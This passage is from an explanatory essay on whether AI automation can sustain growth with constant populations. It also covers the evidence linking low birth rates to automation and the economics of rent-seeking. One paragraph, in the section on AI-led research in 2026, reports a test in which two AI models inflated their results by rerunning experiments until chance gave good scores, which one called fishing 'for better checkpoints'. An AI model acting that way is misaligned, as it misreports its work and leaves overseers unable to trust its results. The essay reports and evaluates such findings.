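Some economists think that automated research could speed up growth as well as sustain it. For most of history, higher output fed more people, and more people found more ideas, so growth sped up. This loop broke around 1900, when richer families began to have fewer children. Machines could restore it, because an economy can turn extra output into extra machines whatever the birth rate. In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tentatively gave a 30% probability to explosive growth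 this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Jones and Tonetti list his report among several works that treat such growth as possible, along with *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2020), by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, and *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI that links spending on computing to automation and growth.

Aghion and colleagues use the term "growth explosion" for two outcomes. In the milder one, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. In the stronger one, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Infinite output is impossible, so the stronger result means that growth becomes extremely fast until something outside the model stops it.

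If machines do all the research but people still make the goods, growth explodes only if d, which measures how quickly discoveries get harder as knowledge grows, is below 1. Doubling knowledge doubles output and therefore the number of machines, but at d = 3 it also makes the next discovery eight times harder, so the growth rate falls to a quarter of its previous level. On Jones's estimates of 2 to 3, growth in this economy would slow over time even with fully automated research.

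Automating goods as well relaxes the condition. Aghion and colleagues work this out for an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, where no single task can hold back the total. If machines' weight is m_R in research and m_G in goods, output becomes infinite in finite time when

m_R / ((1 − m_G) × d) > 1

If machines have the same weight in goods and research, an explosion requires that weight to be more than three quarters of the total at d = 3, and more than half at d = 1. Capital earns 42% of income in US private business. If machines had that weight in research too, the left-hand side would be 0.24 at d = 3. When machines do every task in goods and research, the equations give an explosion for any value of d, provided that machines produce more than enough to replace themselves. Trammell found a mistake in the published proof for partly automated economies and supplied a correct proof.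 Jones's annotated copy of the chapter also links to a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

The evidence puts σ well below 1, which makes the requirement much stricter. People's share of the tasks must either fall to zero or shrink towards zero fast enough.

### Limits on automated research

Some of the objections apply even if machines can do every research task. Ideas may get harder to find because the best ones go first, for machines as well as people. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing and write that AI might fix a problem with the fishermen, but "it would not change what is in the pond." Another reason for a high d is that each generation of scientists must study longer to reach the frontier. A machine that can absorb far more of the literature might avoid this burden, so automation could lower d. Nobody yet knows how much of the measured difficulty comes from the limits of human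 learning.

Physical limits also constrain output. A power station can turn only part of its heat into electricity, however well it is designed. If σ is below 1, output ultimately depends on things that are essential and hard to improve. Aghion and colleagues therefore distinguish an explosion in intelligence from an explosion in output. An AI that improves its own reasoning could become enormously intelligent and still add only modestly to output, unless it also found ways to speed up physical work.

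Benjamin Jones, one of the three economists behind the task model of research, also emphasizes the remaining tasks in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). Jones and Tonetti describe the paper's focus as the share of research costs that automated tasks account for. In the formula for infinitely productive software, the gain in research effort depends on that share and on σ. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up half of research costs, research effort would double at σ = 0.5 but rise only 35% at σ = 0.3. With a constant population, either gain would be a one-off.

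The remaining half might consist of running experiments, collecting data and judging which results to trust. Drug trials take years because the effects on patients take time to appear. AI research is also constrained by experiments, since testing an idea for a better model means training one, and the supply of chips limits how many tests anyone can run. Ho and Whitfill ask how much faster AI would progress if a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, worked on it. They find that the data and assumptions behind existing answers are weaker than most people realise, and recommend experiments to get better evidence. Whether optimists or sceptics about faster progress are right depends on how easily thinking can substitute for chips, an empirical question that nobody has settled.

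Automating research could also weaken firms' incentive to innovate. In Aghion and colleagues' model, an innovation takes two steps, and machines can do only the first. If AI produces first steps so quickly that each new product displaces the last one almost at once, firms can't earn back what they spend on the human step. They then stop paying for human research, and growth tapers off. Longer-lasting patents or public funding could soften this effect, since it depends more on how societies pay for research than on what machines can do.

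### The Jones–Tonetti simulation

Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy that automates both the production of goods and research. New ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces more ideas. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. The tasks that people still have to do are weak links that slow it down.

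In the widely quoted results of the January 2026 version, output per person is 4% above its previous trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. Adding a one-time 25% rise in research productivity brings the gain after twenty years to 22%, so the gradual result depends heavily on assuming that AI doesn't suddenly make research more efficient.

Jones and Tonetti run the model with three long-run outcomes. Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year if people must always do a few of the tasks, and explodes if machines can take over all of them by some date. In the middle case, their baseline, people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. When automation follows its historical pattern, the three paths are almost identical for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures over that period which path the economy is on.

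The March version replaces the January figures and adds a much faster scenario. If AI continues historical patterns, output per person is 13% above trend by 2060. The figure is 15% in slides that Jones presented in May. The faster scenario assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Annual growth then starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

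All of these runs assume that the population grows 1% a year, so none of them answers the question for a constant population. The long-run formula for the middle ending does. It uses a number Φ, the ratio of growth in output per person to growth in total output once the economy has settled down:

long-run growth of output per person = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

When population growth n is zero, economic growth fades to zero if Φ is below 1, can be steady if Φ is exactly 1, and explodes if Φ is above 1.

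| Middle ending | January 2026 | March 2026, AI continues the past | March 2026, machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Output per person in 2060 | 19% above trend | 13% above trend | Infinite before 2060 |
| Φ | 1.40 | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Long run with 1% population growth | Explodes | 19% a year | Explodes |
| Long run with a constant population | Explodes | Fades to zero | Explodes |

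Between January and March, the main forecast for a constant population switched from explosive growth to no growth, although predicted output in 2060 barely changed. The model gives 19% growth a year with a slowly growing population and none with a constant one, so it is too sensitive to Φ to predict the very long run.

Over a century the difference is much smaller. Jones and Tonetti approximate the faster scenario with an equation in which the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power Φ − 1. With Φ = 0.95 and a constant population, growth in this equation falls from 2% a year to about 1.8% after a hundred years. Growth would probably slow more at first in the full model, because research budgets would lose the boost from a growing population. Even so, it slows far less than in Jones's equation without automation, where growth falls by three quarters in a century at d = 3.

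This reassuring result depends on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast businesses automated their tasks. If the true rate were half as high, Jones and Tonetti's approximation for Φ would give about 0.57, and growth would fall from 2% to about 1.1% over the century. The November version also appears to use a lower σ, which would reduce Φ to about 0.88 if nothing else changed.

AI company leaders expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who says AI could push growth to something like 10% to 15% a year. They add that growth reaches double digits only in the "extreme" scenario of Anthropic's own economic model. In the Jones–Tonetti model, growth reaches rates like Amodei's only if machines throughout the economy, including those that build houses and care for patients, improve as fast as computers.

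### AI-led research in 2026

Mathematics is where machines have come closest to doing whole research projects. By early September 2026, OpenAI had published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Moll and Imas cite it as a sign that the explosion in AI's abilities is already under way.

Machines can therefore do more than routine research. The solution is weaker evidence about growth, because mathematics lacks many of the usual weak links. Proofs need no experiments, and a computer can check them step by step, so nobody has to spend months deciding whether to trust them. Growth in output per person also depends on fields such as medicine, materials and energy, where testing is slow and expensive.

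AI research lies between the two. A computer can score a new training method automatically, but only after expensive experiments, and a person still has to judge whether the gain is real. Leading AI companies say they are building automated AI researchers.

An independent test suggests that the companies are still far from automating AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new method for the later stage of training an AI model, and compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at best 15% of the human method's gain, once Epoch allowed for its slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

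Both models also made their results look better than they were. They reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a good score, which Fable 5 described in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People therefore had to check everything, and their time became another weak link. Newer models still did not fully match the human method, even though they had probably seen it in their training data. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

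The test covers one invention, so it can show that AI research is not yet fully automatic, but it gives little evidence of how much of that research is automated. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. According to the article, most earlier tests used narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. This may be why AI looks strong in mathematics and on benchmarks but weaker at deciding what is worth finding out.

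Newer models do not change this much. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But models are improving so fast that any such result will soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluation group METR that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

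The growth formula depends on θ, the rate at which people's share of research tasks is shrinking, which hardly anyone has measured. In slides for the Hoover Institution (2025), Jones noted that most kinds of research are harder to study than software because economists would have to measure the output of ideas. Epoch AI has made a start on AI research by listing more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. The ratings are the group's own judgements, and a single round shows only the current level of automation. Rating the same tasks every year would give an estimate of θ for AI research, though biology and engineering could well have very different rates.

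## Whether a shortage of young workers speeds up automation

The growth formulas so far treat the pace of automation as given, but firms have more reason to automate where workers are scarce and expensive. Economists call this induced automation. John Hicks proposed the general idea in 1932, and H. J. Habakkuk used it in 1962 to explain why American firms took up labour-saving machines faster than British ones in the nineteenth century. If the effect is strong, a country whose population stops growing will get some of the productivity growth it needs without a change in policy.

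### Technologies that replace workers and technologies that need them

A shortage of workers encourages labour-saving technology, which lowers the value of an extra worker, and discourages technology that makes workers more useful. For example, when welders are scarce, a robot welder is worth more, but a better hand-held torch is worth less because there are fewer people to use it. Daron Acemoglu set out this distinction formally in 2010. The economics blogger Noah Smith adds that a smaller population is also a smaller market for new products. He cites a 2004 paper in which Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found that population growth increases pharmaceutical innovation.

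Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, work out when a shortage of young workers raises a country's total output. In their model, output depends on young workers, older workers, capital and the extent of automation, θ. A single supplier develops the automation technology and chooses the θ that brings it the most profit. If young workers earn a share s_L of national income, losing 1% of them directly lowers output by s_L%. The supplier then changes θ, and the full effect is

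% change in output for each 1% change in young workers = s_L × (1 − ε_Lθ / ε_θθ)

Here ε_Lθ is the percentage by which 1% more automation lowers what an extra young worker adds to output, and ε_θθ is the percentage by which it lowers what further automation adds. A shortage of young workers raises total output if and only if ε_Lθ is greater than ε_θθ. This means automation must be a strong replacement for young workers, and its returns must not diminish too quickly.

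Suppose young workers earn 40% of national income and their number falls 10%. The direct loss is 4% of output. If the ratio of the two elasticities is 0.5, extra automation recovers half the loss and output falls 2%. If the ratio is 1, output stays the same, and if it is 1.5, output rises 2%.

The result that a country could produce more by losing workers depends on a market failure. The supplier collects only part of the benefit of better machines, so it develops too few of them, and a shortage of workers pushes it closer to the right number. If it collected the whole benefit, a little more automation would bring no net gain, and losing workers would simply be a loss. In Jones and Tonetti's task model, a firm similarly saves nothing at the moment it switches a task to a machine.

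The paper's worked example of automation also assumes that tasks substitute for one another fairly easily, with an elasticity above 1, whereas Jones and Tonetti put it at 0.3 or lower. If people do the tasks that hold output back and machines are plentiful, more automation makes an extra worker more valuable, because workers can concentrate on those tasks. By Acemoglu's definition, such automation isn't labour-saving, and a smaller workforce weakens the incentive to invent more of it. High wages would still push firms to buy machines that already exist. So there is a good theoretical case that a shortage of workers speeds up the adoption of automation, and a weaker one that it speeds up invention.

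### Ageing and robots

The best-documented case of adoption is industrial robots, which mostly do manual production work. In most countries, young and middle-aged adults do this work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Demographics and Automation*, argue that ageing creates a shortage of these workers. They found that countries that aged faster adopted more robots and produced more automation inventions, with a stronger response in industries that rely more on middle-aged workers. According to MIT News, ageing alone accounts for 35% of the variation in robot adoption among countries.

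The industry pattern is more convincing evidence than a plain comparison of countries. Rich countries tend to have older populations and more robots, but wealth alone would not explain why the robots went mainly to industries that were losing their usual workers. The evidence on output is more limited. Productivity rose and labour's share of income fell in industries where automation was easier, relative to other industries. The 2018 version by Acemoglu and Restrepo describes the effect of ageing on productivity as ambiguous once technology responds.

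Klaus Prettner and Ana Lucia Abeliansky have tested a related prediction of Prettner's robot model, in which savers choose between robots and ordinary capital such as buildings. A growing workforce keeps wages low and makes ordinary capital more profitable, so savers don't invest in robots. When the workforce stops growing, wages rise and savers switch to robots. In a version of the model with skilled and unskilled workers, raising population growth from 0.9% to 1% a year leaves a country with about 2% less automation capital a generation later.

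Abeliansky and Prettner (2023), in *Automation and population growth*, used data on 60 countries from 1993 to 2013 and found that 1% more population growth goes with about 2% slower growth in robot density, the number of robots per thousand inhabitants. Both percentages are relative changes in growth rates. If robot density was growing 10% and population growth rose from 1% to 1.01%, robot density would grow roughly 9.8%.

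The 2% figure comes from following each country over time. When Abeliansky and Prettner pooled all the countries without allowing for their permanent differences, the estimate was a quarter as large and could not be distinguished from zero. They defend the larger figure by arguing that countries differ in lasting ways that affect robot use. This is reasonable, but it means the result rests on fairly small changes in population growth within each country. Their measure of population growth also includes migration, which depends on how well the economy is doing.

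### Birth rates and output since 1950

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues avoid the migration problem by using births. People born in 1950 reached working age around 1970, and economic events after 1970 could not change how many had been born. The main comparison covers 107 countries with more than a million people in 2019, excluding tax havens, such as Ireland and Singapore, and countries in crisis, such as Syria and Venezuela. They relate each country's birth rate in 1950, in births per 100 people, to its growth in output per working-age adult (aged 20 to 70) from 1970 to 2020. They compare countries that had similar incomes and similar numbers of younger and older adults in 1970.

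A birth rate one point lower in 1950 goes with 23 log points, or about 26%, more output per working-age adult by 2020. The estimate is about twice its standard error of 11 log points, which is roughly the threshold for distinguishing it from zero. Over fifty years, the difference amounts to nearly half a percentage point of growth a year. The United States had a birth rate 1.6 points below Mexico's in 1950, which on this estimate would explain 74% of the gap between their growth rates. That seems a lot for one cause, given how much else differed between the two countries.

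The timing supports a causal reading. Countries with low birth rates did not grow unusually fast before the smaller generation turned 20. After that, the gap between them and other countries widened to 22 log points in 20 years and 29 in 40. If these countries had already been growing faster, the gap should have opened earlier.

Total GDP barely differed between countries with high and low birth rates. Thirty years after the smaller generation reaches working age, a birth rate one point lower means about 16 log points fewer working-age adults. With a labour share of 0.6, the direct loss of output is

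0.6 × 16 = 9.6 log points

Output per adult would still rise by 16 − 9.6 = 6.4 points, because each remaining worker would have more machines. For total output to stay level, technology and extra capital must make up the 9.6 points. The standard growth model predicts that capital would instead shrink along with the workforce. Acemoglu and colleagues found that countries with lower birth rates ended up with more capital, and with TFP about 15 log points higher after thirty years, which would more than cover the loss.

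The GDP result is imprecise. In the fifty-year comparison, a birth rate one point lower goes with total GDP 2 log points lower, with a standard error of 14, so the plausible range runs from a loss of about 29 points to a gain of about 25. By 2020 the workforce was about 25 points smaller, which would by itself reduce GDP by 15 points. That is well inside the range, so the fifty-year data cannot show whether the loss was fully offset or not offset at all. As Smith puts it, "we can't find a negative impact." Comparisons over 25 years are more informative. They show total GDP 13 points higher where the birth rate was one point lower, with a standard error of 6, or 7 points higher with a standard error of 7 after allowing for differences between continents.

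The second body of evidence comes from 722 US commuting zones, areas where most residents both live and work. The outcome is the average weekly wage, adjusted for changes in workers' age, sex, race and education. A birth rate one point lower in 1940 is associated with 15 log points more wage growth between 1960 and 2020 (standard error 4). Employment fell by only about 7%, less than half the population effect across countries, because local birth rates return towards the average sooner. The loss to be offset is therefore only about 4.2 points.

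Wages can rise more than living standards. In a separate test covering 1980 to 2020, the gain was 11 log points for adjusted wages and 5 for income per person, with a standard error of 3 for each.

### Signs of a technological response

Output per worker can rise without automation, so Acemoglu and colleagues looked for signs of labour-saving technology. Countries with lower birth rates moved towards high-tech exports, and US zones with lower birth rates moved towards industries that spend heavily on research. They also sorted inventions patented in the United States in three ways. In one of these classifications, a birth rate one point lower is associated with a rise in the share of computing and communications patents of about 10 percentage points across countries and about 14 points across US zones. Both results are statistically significant.

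The most direct test uses patents for automation itself, but it gives the weakest result. The researchers identified these patents by comparing their text with official descriptions of what workers do in each occupation. The share of automation patents rose by about 7 points across countries and across US zones, with standard errors of 9 and 5 points respectively. Patents are a poor guide here because they show where firms invent things and only partly where they use them. The figures for TFP in US industries are too noisy to help.

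The case for technology also depends on ruling out other explanations. Smaller families might allow more women to take paid work, but across countries lower birth rates went with less paid work by women. Parents with fewer children might spend more on each child's education, but across countries lower birth rates also went with fewer years of schooling. In the US zones, the share of young adults with degrees rose about 2 percentage points, enough to explain only 1.5 of the 10 or more log points of wage growth. Acemoglu and colleagues also found little sign that workers left farming sooner. They acknowledge that their evidence for technology is indirect.

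### Fewer people or older people

A fall in births makes a population both smaller and older, so birth rates alone cannot show whether size or age matters. Acemoglu and colleagues use deaths in the Second World War to separate the two. Military deaths were mostly of young men, so they made populations older as well as smaller, while civilian deaths were spread across all ages and mainly made populations smaller.

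Across 31 countries, losing 1% of the 1935 population as soldiers is associated with GDP per person 9.1 log points higher in 1985 (standard error 3.7), while losing 1% as civilians is associated with a figure 3.6 points lower (standard error 2.7). Among the 18 countries with good data on age, GDP per person is 4.5 points higher for military deaths and 4.6 points lower for civilian deaths. The researchers conclude that growth came from a shortage of young workers in particular, and that a smaller population does not help by itself. The lower GDP per person after civilian deaths fits the theory that fewer people mean fewer ideas, but with so few countries it could easily have other causes.

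Germany and Japan lost a great many soldiers in the Second World War, but they also rebuilt their industry afterwards under new political systems and with American support. Their growth might therefore have been just as fast with more young men. A study by Bergeaud, Chaniot and Malgouyres, which Acemoglu and colleagues cite, avoids much of this problem by comparing regions within France after the First World War. Regions that lost more soldiers later produced more labour-saving patents.

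### What happens when the comparison includes more controls

Birth rates in 1950 differed for reasons that may also have affected growth, such as education. The table shows how the estimated gain from a birth rate one point lower changes as Acemoglu and colleagues control for more of these differences. Gains are measured in log points of output per working-age adult for countries and log points of adjusted wages for US zones, with standard errors in brackets.

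| Extra controls | Countries, 1970–2020 | Countries, two 25-year periods | US commuting zones, 1960–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 (11) | 22 (5) | 15 (4) |
| Education | 17 (11) | 18 (5) | 12 (3) |
| Urbanisation | 21 (11) | 21 (5) | 15 (4) |
| World region or US region | 17 (12) | 15 (6) | 13 (3) |
| All of these together | 4 (12) | 11 (6) | 7 (2) |

For the US zones, the last row also includes the initial shares of manufacturing and farming.

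With every control included, the fifty-year estimate for countries shrinks to −0.04 (standard error 0.12), which is indistinguishable from zero. Acemoglu and colleagues say the data can no longer identify the effect with so many controls. That is a fair reading, because the range around −0.04 still includes −0.23. But the range also includes a moderate effect in the opposite direction, and the estimate turns positive when they measure birth rates in logarithms. The population-weighted version of the table exactly repeats two unweighted columns, apparently by mistake, so it offers no independent check.

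Smith argues that the steady weakening is a reason to worry about factors the researchers could not control for. The most obvious omission is institutions, such as property rights and limits on rulers' power, which Acemoglu has long argued are the main cause of development. If countries with better institutions had lower birth rates in 1950, some of the growth that the paper credits to scarce workers came from institutions. Comparing each country with itself across the two 25-year periods controls for any fixed difference between countries. The gain is then 9 points, with a standard error of 8, so the effect has the expected sign but could easily be due to chance.

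The US result holds up better, since all the zones share national institutions and the estimate stays clearly above zero. Smith objects that cities are not separate economies. New York, San Francisco and Boston had low birth rates in 1940, and after 1970 they attracted talented people and high-paying industries from the rest of the country. Their wages would have risen fast whatever their birth rates had been. A robot patented in Boston can also be used in Gary, Indiana, and the zones with the most exposure to robots include Detroit and Muncie, which were not where wages grew fastest.

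Adjusting wages for education removes some of this sorting but misses talents that a degree does not measure. The gain is still 9 points, with a standard error of 2, when each zone has its own steady trend, but a steady trend does not capture sorting that began around 1970. In an appendix, Acemoglu and colleagues also report a tougher test that controls for each zone's initial mix of industries and lets the effect of that mix vary over time. In the 30-year comparisons, this reduces the gain from 11 log points to 7. With all the other controls added it is under 3, and with separate trends for each zone it is 2, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. A large part of the US effect may therefore reflect the industries each place started with.

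### Studies that find ageing harmful

Maestas, Mullen and Powell (2023) found that US states whose populations aged faster had slower growth in GDP per person. They predicted each state's ageing from its earlier age structure, because workers move towards booming states. Their main estimate implies that a 10% rise in the share of people over 60 lowers GDP per person by about 5% over a decade.

Acemoglu and colleagues reproduced the result of Maestas and colleagues, but found that the effect almost disappears without the controls for each state's industries. Without Alaska, Hawaii and Washington DC, it shrinks by about a third and is no longer distinguishable from zero. This is an effective reply, but their own estimate for countries also depends on the choice of controls. Both findings can be true, because Maestas and colleagues measure output per person, which retirement lowers even when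 each remaining worker earns more.

Hayashi (2025) studied 52 countries that had completed the shift to low fertility and long lives. Growth from 1990 to 2020 was slower in those with more people aged 50 to 79 for each person aged 20 to 49. Hayashi estimates that a 10% higher ratio lowers growth in GDP per person by about 0.36 percentage points a year. According to Smith, lower birth rates in Hayashi's data seem to help countries with fertility above replacement and hurt those already below it.

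Acemoglu and colleagues object that Hayashi compares growth in income with the level of ageing. When they use the change in ageing instead, the harmful effect vanishes, and across all countries ageing goes with faster growth. But Hayashi argues that younger workers do the research, so the number of young people affects the growth rate. Comparing a level with a growth rate is the right test of that theory, and Jones's equation has the same form. Acemoglu and colleagues' stronger reply is that adding Hayashi's ratio to their own comparison hardly changes the effect of birth rates, even in the countries with low fertility.

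Smith also cites Aksoy and colleagues (2019), who linked low population growth to slower economic growth in rich countries between 1970 and 2014. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that such studies cover shorter periods and do not use differences in birth rates. The gains in their data take decades to build up, so a ten-year study could miss them. But a slow effect is also harder to distinguish from other changes over the same decades.

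### Applying the estimates to constant and shrinking populations

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, in a passage that Smith quotes, argues that none of this evidence applies to today's lowest birth rates. At 1.56 births per woman, each generation is 76% as large as the last, and about 40% of the population remains after a century. At 0.75 births, each generation is 37% as large, and only about 3.5% remains. A statistical comparison might nevertheless class both rates as low fertility. The data behind the 2026 paper contain nothing like the second case, and Acemoglu and colleagues accept that the coming declines, particularly China's, fall outside the historical evidence.

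The objection is weaker for a population that merely stops growing. If people live 80 years on average, a stationary population has one birth a year for every 80 people, or 1.25 per 100. That is just below the range for the seven large rich economies in the early 1950s, when birth rates ran from about 1.5 per 100 in Britain to 2.7 in Canada. A fall from the world's 2025 birth rate of 1.71 per 100 to 1.25 would raise output per working-age adult by about 11 log points on the main estimate, or roughly 0.2 percentage points of growth a year for fifty years. With all the controls included, the gain would be about 2 log points in total. Either way the gain is one-off, because young workers stop becoming scarcer once the age mix settles.

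Future technology may also not be able to do what past technology did. Smith notes that Acemoglu has argued elsewhere that modern automation pushes down wages and does little for productivity. At the pace of Acemoglu's 2024 forecast, AI would raise TFP by only about 2% in thirty years, while the offset requires 9.6 points. Even if that forecast is too low, a country could not rely on both arguments at once.

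*The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) simulates the world economy to 2100 in a model with 17 regions. Each year, every region uses either its 2017 technology or a newer one that needs more capital and fewer low-skilled workers, whichever produces more. In one experiment, women everywhere have half a child fewer than in the UN's main projection. World population in 2100 is 31.5% lower as a result and world GDP is 32.3% lower, so output per person is almost the same as without the drop in births. In 2050, output per person is 9.5% higher, because there are fewer children to support and people save more.

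The near-constant output per person follows largely from the assumptions. Benzell and colleagues fix each region's TFP growth in advance, so a smaller population doesn't lead to fewer new ideas or more labour-saving inventions. Regions can respond only by choosing between the two technologies, and birth rates barely affect that choice. The paper compares the UN's 2017 projections with those of 2024, which cut China's projected population in 2100 from 1.03 billion to about 640 million. Under the newer projections, China adopts the newer technology in 2024 instead of 2028, and Russia in 2018 instead of 2019. India, Brazil and Africa south of the Sahara do not adopt it this century under either projection.

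A shortage of young workers has so little effect in the model because capital moves freely between countries. When China's workforce shrinks, part of its capital goes abroad instead of increasing the amount available to each remaining worker, and the average Chinese wage in 2100 is only 2% higher than it would have been with 400 million more people. In Abeliansky and Prettner's model, savings stay at home, so a shortage of workers makes robots profitable much sooner. Actual economies lie somewhere between fully mobile capital and capital that never leaves the country.

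In the simulation, the type of technology available affects when regions automate far more than the number of births does. In a scenario where AI raises capital's share of US income to 60% by 2050, the newer technology needs so much capital that regions with cheap labour wait longer to adopt it. China adopts it in 2042 under the 2024 population projections and in 2044 under the older ones. The lower birth rate in the 2024 projections brings adoption forward by two years, compared with the eighteen-year delay caused by China's low wages.

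## What counts as rent-seeking

The growth models leave out rent-seeking. Outside economics the word is often just an insult, but it has a fairly exact meaning.

### Rents and the cost of competing for them

In economics, a rent is the part of an income that exceeds what the same person, machine or piece of land could earn in its next best use. If a taxi driver could earn $40,000 in another job but earns $70,000 because the city issues few taxi licences, the driver's rent is $30,000. Rent-seeking means spending working time or other real resources to win or keep a rent at other people's expense.

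Passengers pay the driver's rent through higher fares, but the driver gains what they lose, so the transfer itself does not make society poorer. Society loses the time and money that people spend on winning the licence or stopping somebody else from winning it. The economist Gordon Tullock published this argument in 1967, using theft as one example. Stolen money still exists, but the thief's time and the resources used to make the owner's locks could have produced something else. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, add that thieves use up their time before anyone knows which of them will succeed, so the time spent on failed attempts is lost too.

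Tullock was trying to explain why monopoly seemed almost harmless. In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Tullock (2003) recalls that two estimates had put its cost in the United States at 0.07% and 0.01% of national output. These estimates counted only the sales that high prices prevent, and economists calculated them from profits, which looked modest. But if a firm spends $99 to drive out its rivals and then earns $100 as a monopolist, its accounts show a profit of only $1, so estimates based on profits leave out the $99.

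Anne Krueger reached the same idea independently in 1974 and named it. In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, she studied countries that limited imports by licence. Where governments handed out licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms had a reason to build factories they didn't need. Dividing licences among all applicants instead drew too many small importers into the trade.

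In Krueger's model, the loss can be as large as the rents themselves. Suppose a country has 100 import licences that each bring in $1,000 a year more than the cost of importing, and farm work there pays $10,000 a year. The rents total $100,000 a year. People leave farming to compete for licences until the average income of everyone in the import trade, including those who fail to get a licence, falls to the farm wage. By then, ten people are competing without importing anything, and the country loses the $100,000 of crops they would have grown each year. The loss is somewhat smaller if farm work becomes less productive as more people do it. A tariff that cut imports by the same amount would leave those ten people on the farms.

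Krueger estimated that rents came to 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, mostly from import licences, and that import licences alone were worth about 15% of Turkey's national product in 1968. Both figures are rough. They measure the value of the rents, which equals the loss from rent-seeking only if people spend as much competing for the rents as they are worth.

### Profit, invention, monopoly, corruption and waste

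A firm can seek profit without seeking rents in this sense. When a café does well, somebody opens another one nearby, and customers get more coffee at lower prices. Competition for valuable taxi licences, by contrast, leaves the number of taxis the same.

Invention is a mixed case, because an inventor who is the only seller of a new product for a few years collects a rent, but may have created the product in the hope of earning it. U4, a research centre on corruption, distinguishes temporary monopoly rents, which can encourage technical progress, from permanent ones, which tend to slow growth. The same reasoning underlies patent law, although teams racing for one patent may duplicate each other's work.

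Monopoly pricing causes a loss even if nobody competes for the monopoly. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and people would buy 100 at that price. A monopolist charges $15 and sells 50. The extra $250 paid by the customers who still buy is a transfer to the monopolist. The loss from monopoly pricing is $125, which is how much more the 50 lost sales would have been worth to buyers than they cost to make. If firms also spend $200 on lawyers and lobbyists to become the monopolist, rent-seeking raises the total loss to $325.

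Corruption and rent-seeking overlap, but most rent-seeking is legal. A bribe is a transfer from one person to another, but if customs officers take large bribes, people will spend years trying to get the job. Krueger counts those years as part of the cost.

Plain waste differs from rent-seeking because nobody gains from it. The economist Harvey Leibenstein had suggested in 1966 that monopolies cost more than the estimates implied because sheltered firms become sloppy. Tullock doubted that owners would waste their own money and thought they were spending it to keep competitors out. Both can happen. Better management would fix sloppiness, but it might make a firm more effective at rent-seeking.

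### Tullock's contest

In 1980 Tullock proposed a model of how much rivals spend. It works like a raffle, where each rival's chance of winning equals that rival's share of all the money spent. Only one rival wins, and nobody gets the money back. If n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, the sum at which nobody gains by spending more or less is

spending by each rival = V × (n − 1) / n²

total spending = V × (n − 1) / n

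With two rivals and a prize of $100, each spends $25. At that point one more dollar raises a rival's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth $1, so neither gains by spending more.

| Rivals for a prize of $100 | Each spends | Total spent | Average gain per rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 | $50 | $25 |
| 3 | $22.22 | $66.67 | $11.11 |
| 10 | $9 | $90 | $1 |
| 100 | $0.99 | $99 | $0.01 |

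Krueger's assumption that competition uses up the whole prize is therefore close to the truth when many people can compete, and too pessimistic when few can. The rules also matter. If the highest spender always wins, even two equal rivals spend $100 between them on average. If one rival values the prize at $100 and the other at $50, the raffle rule gives a total of only $33. People in laboratory experiments sometimes spend more than the prize is worth, according to Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*

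### Lawyers, lobbyists, traders, guards and coaches

In the raffle, the spending is useless to everyone except the winner, which is rarely true of real activities. One way to test an activity is to imagine that everyone in it halved their effort. In a pure contest, everyone's chances would stay the same and society would lose nothing. If society would have less of something, the activity also creates value.

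A lawyer who makes a customer pay a builder moves money from one to the other, but enforcing contracts also creates value because it lets people make deals they otherwise wouldn't risk. Without enforcement, builders would demand the whole price in advance or turn down work from strangers. Within a single case, much of the lawyers' work may still cancel out, since each side hires better lawyers in response to the other.

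A lawyer who files a baseless suit uses legal skills to take wealth from others. A company that would have to spend $100,000 on its defence may pay $60,000 to settle. The payment is a transfer, but the economy loses the time that the lawyers and the court spend on the case, plus whatever other companies spend to avoid becoming targets. *Technological Progress and Rent Seeking* (Glode and Ordoñez, 2024) groups suing wealthy defendants with lobbying and predatory trading as ways to take other people's wealth.

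A lobbyist can do useful work and seek rents in the same meeting. A legislator may not know that a draft safety rule would accidentally ban a harmless solvent, and a lobbyist who explains this prevents needless factory closures. The same lobbyist may then ask for a tariff on foreign solvents.

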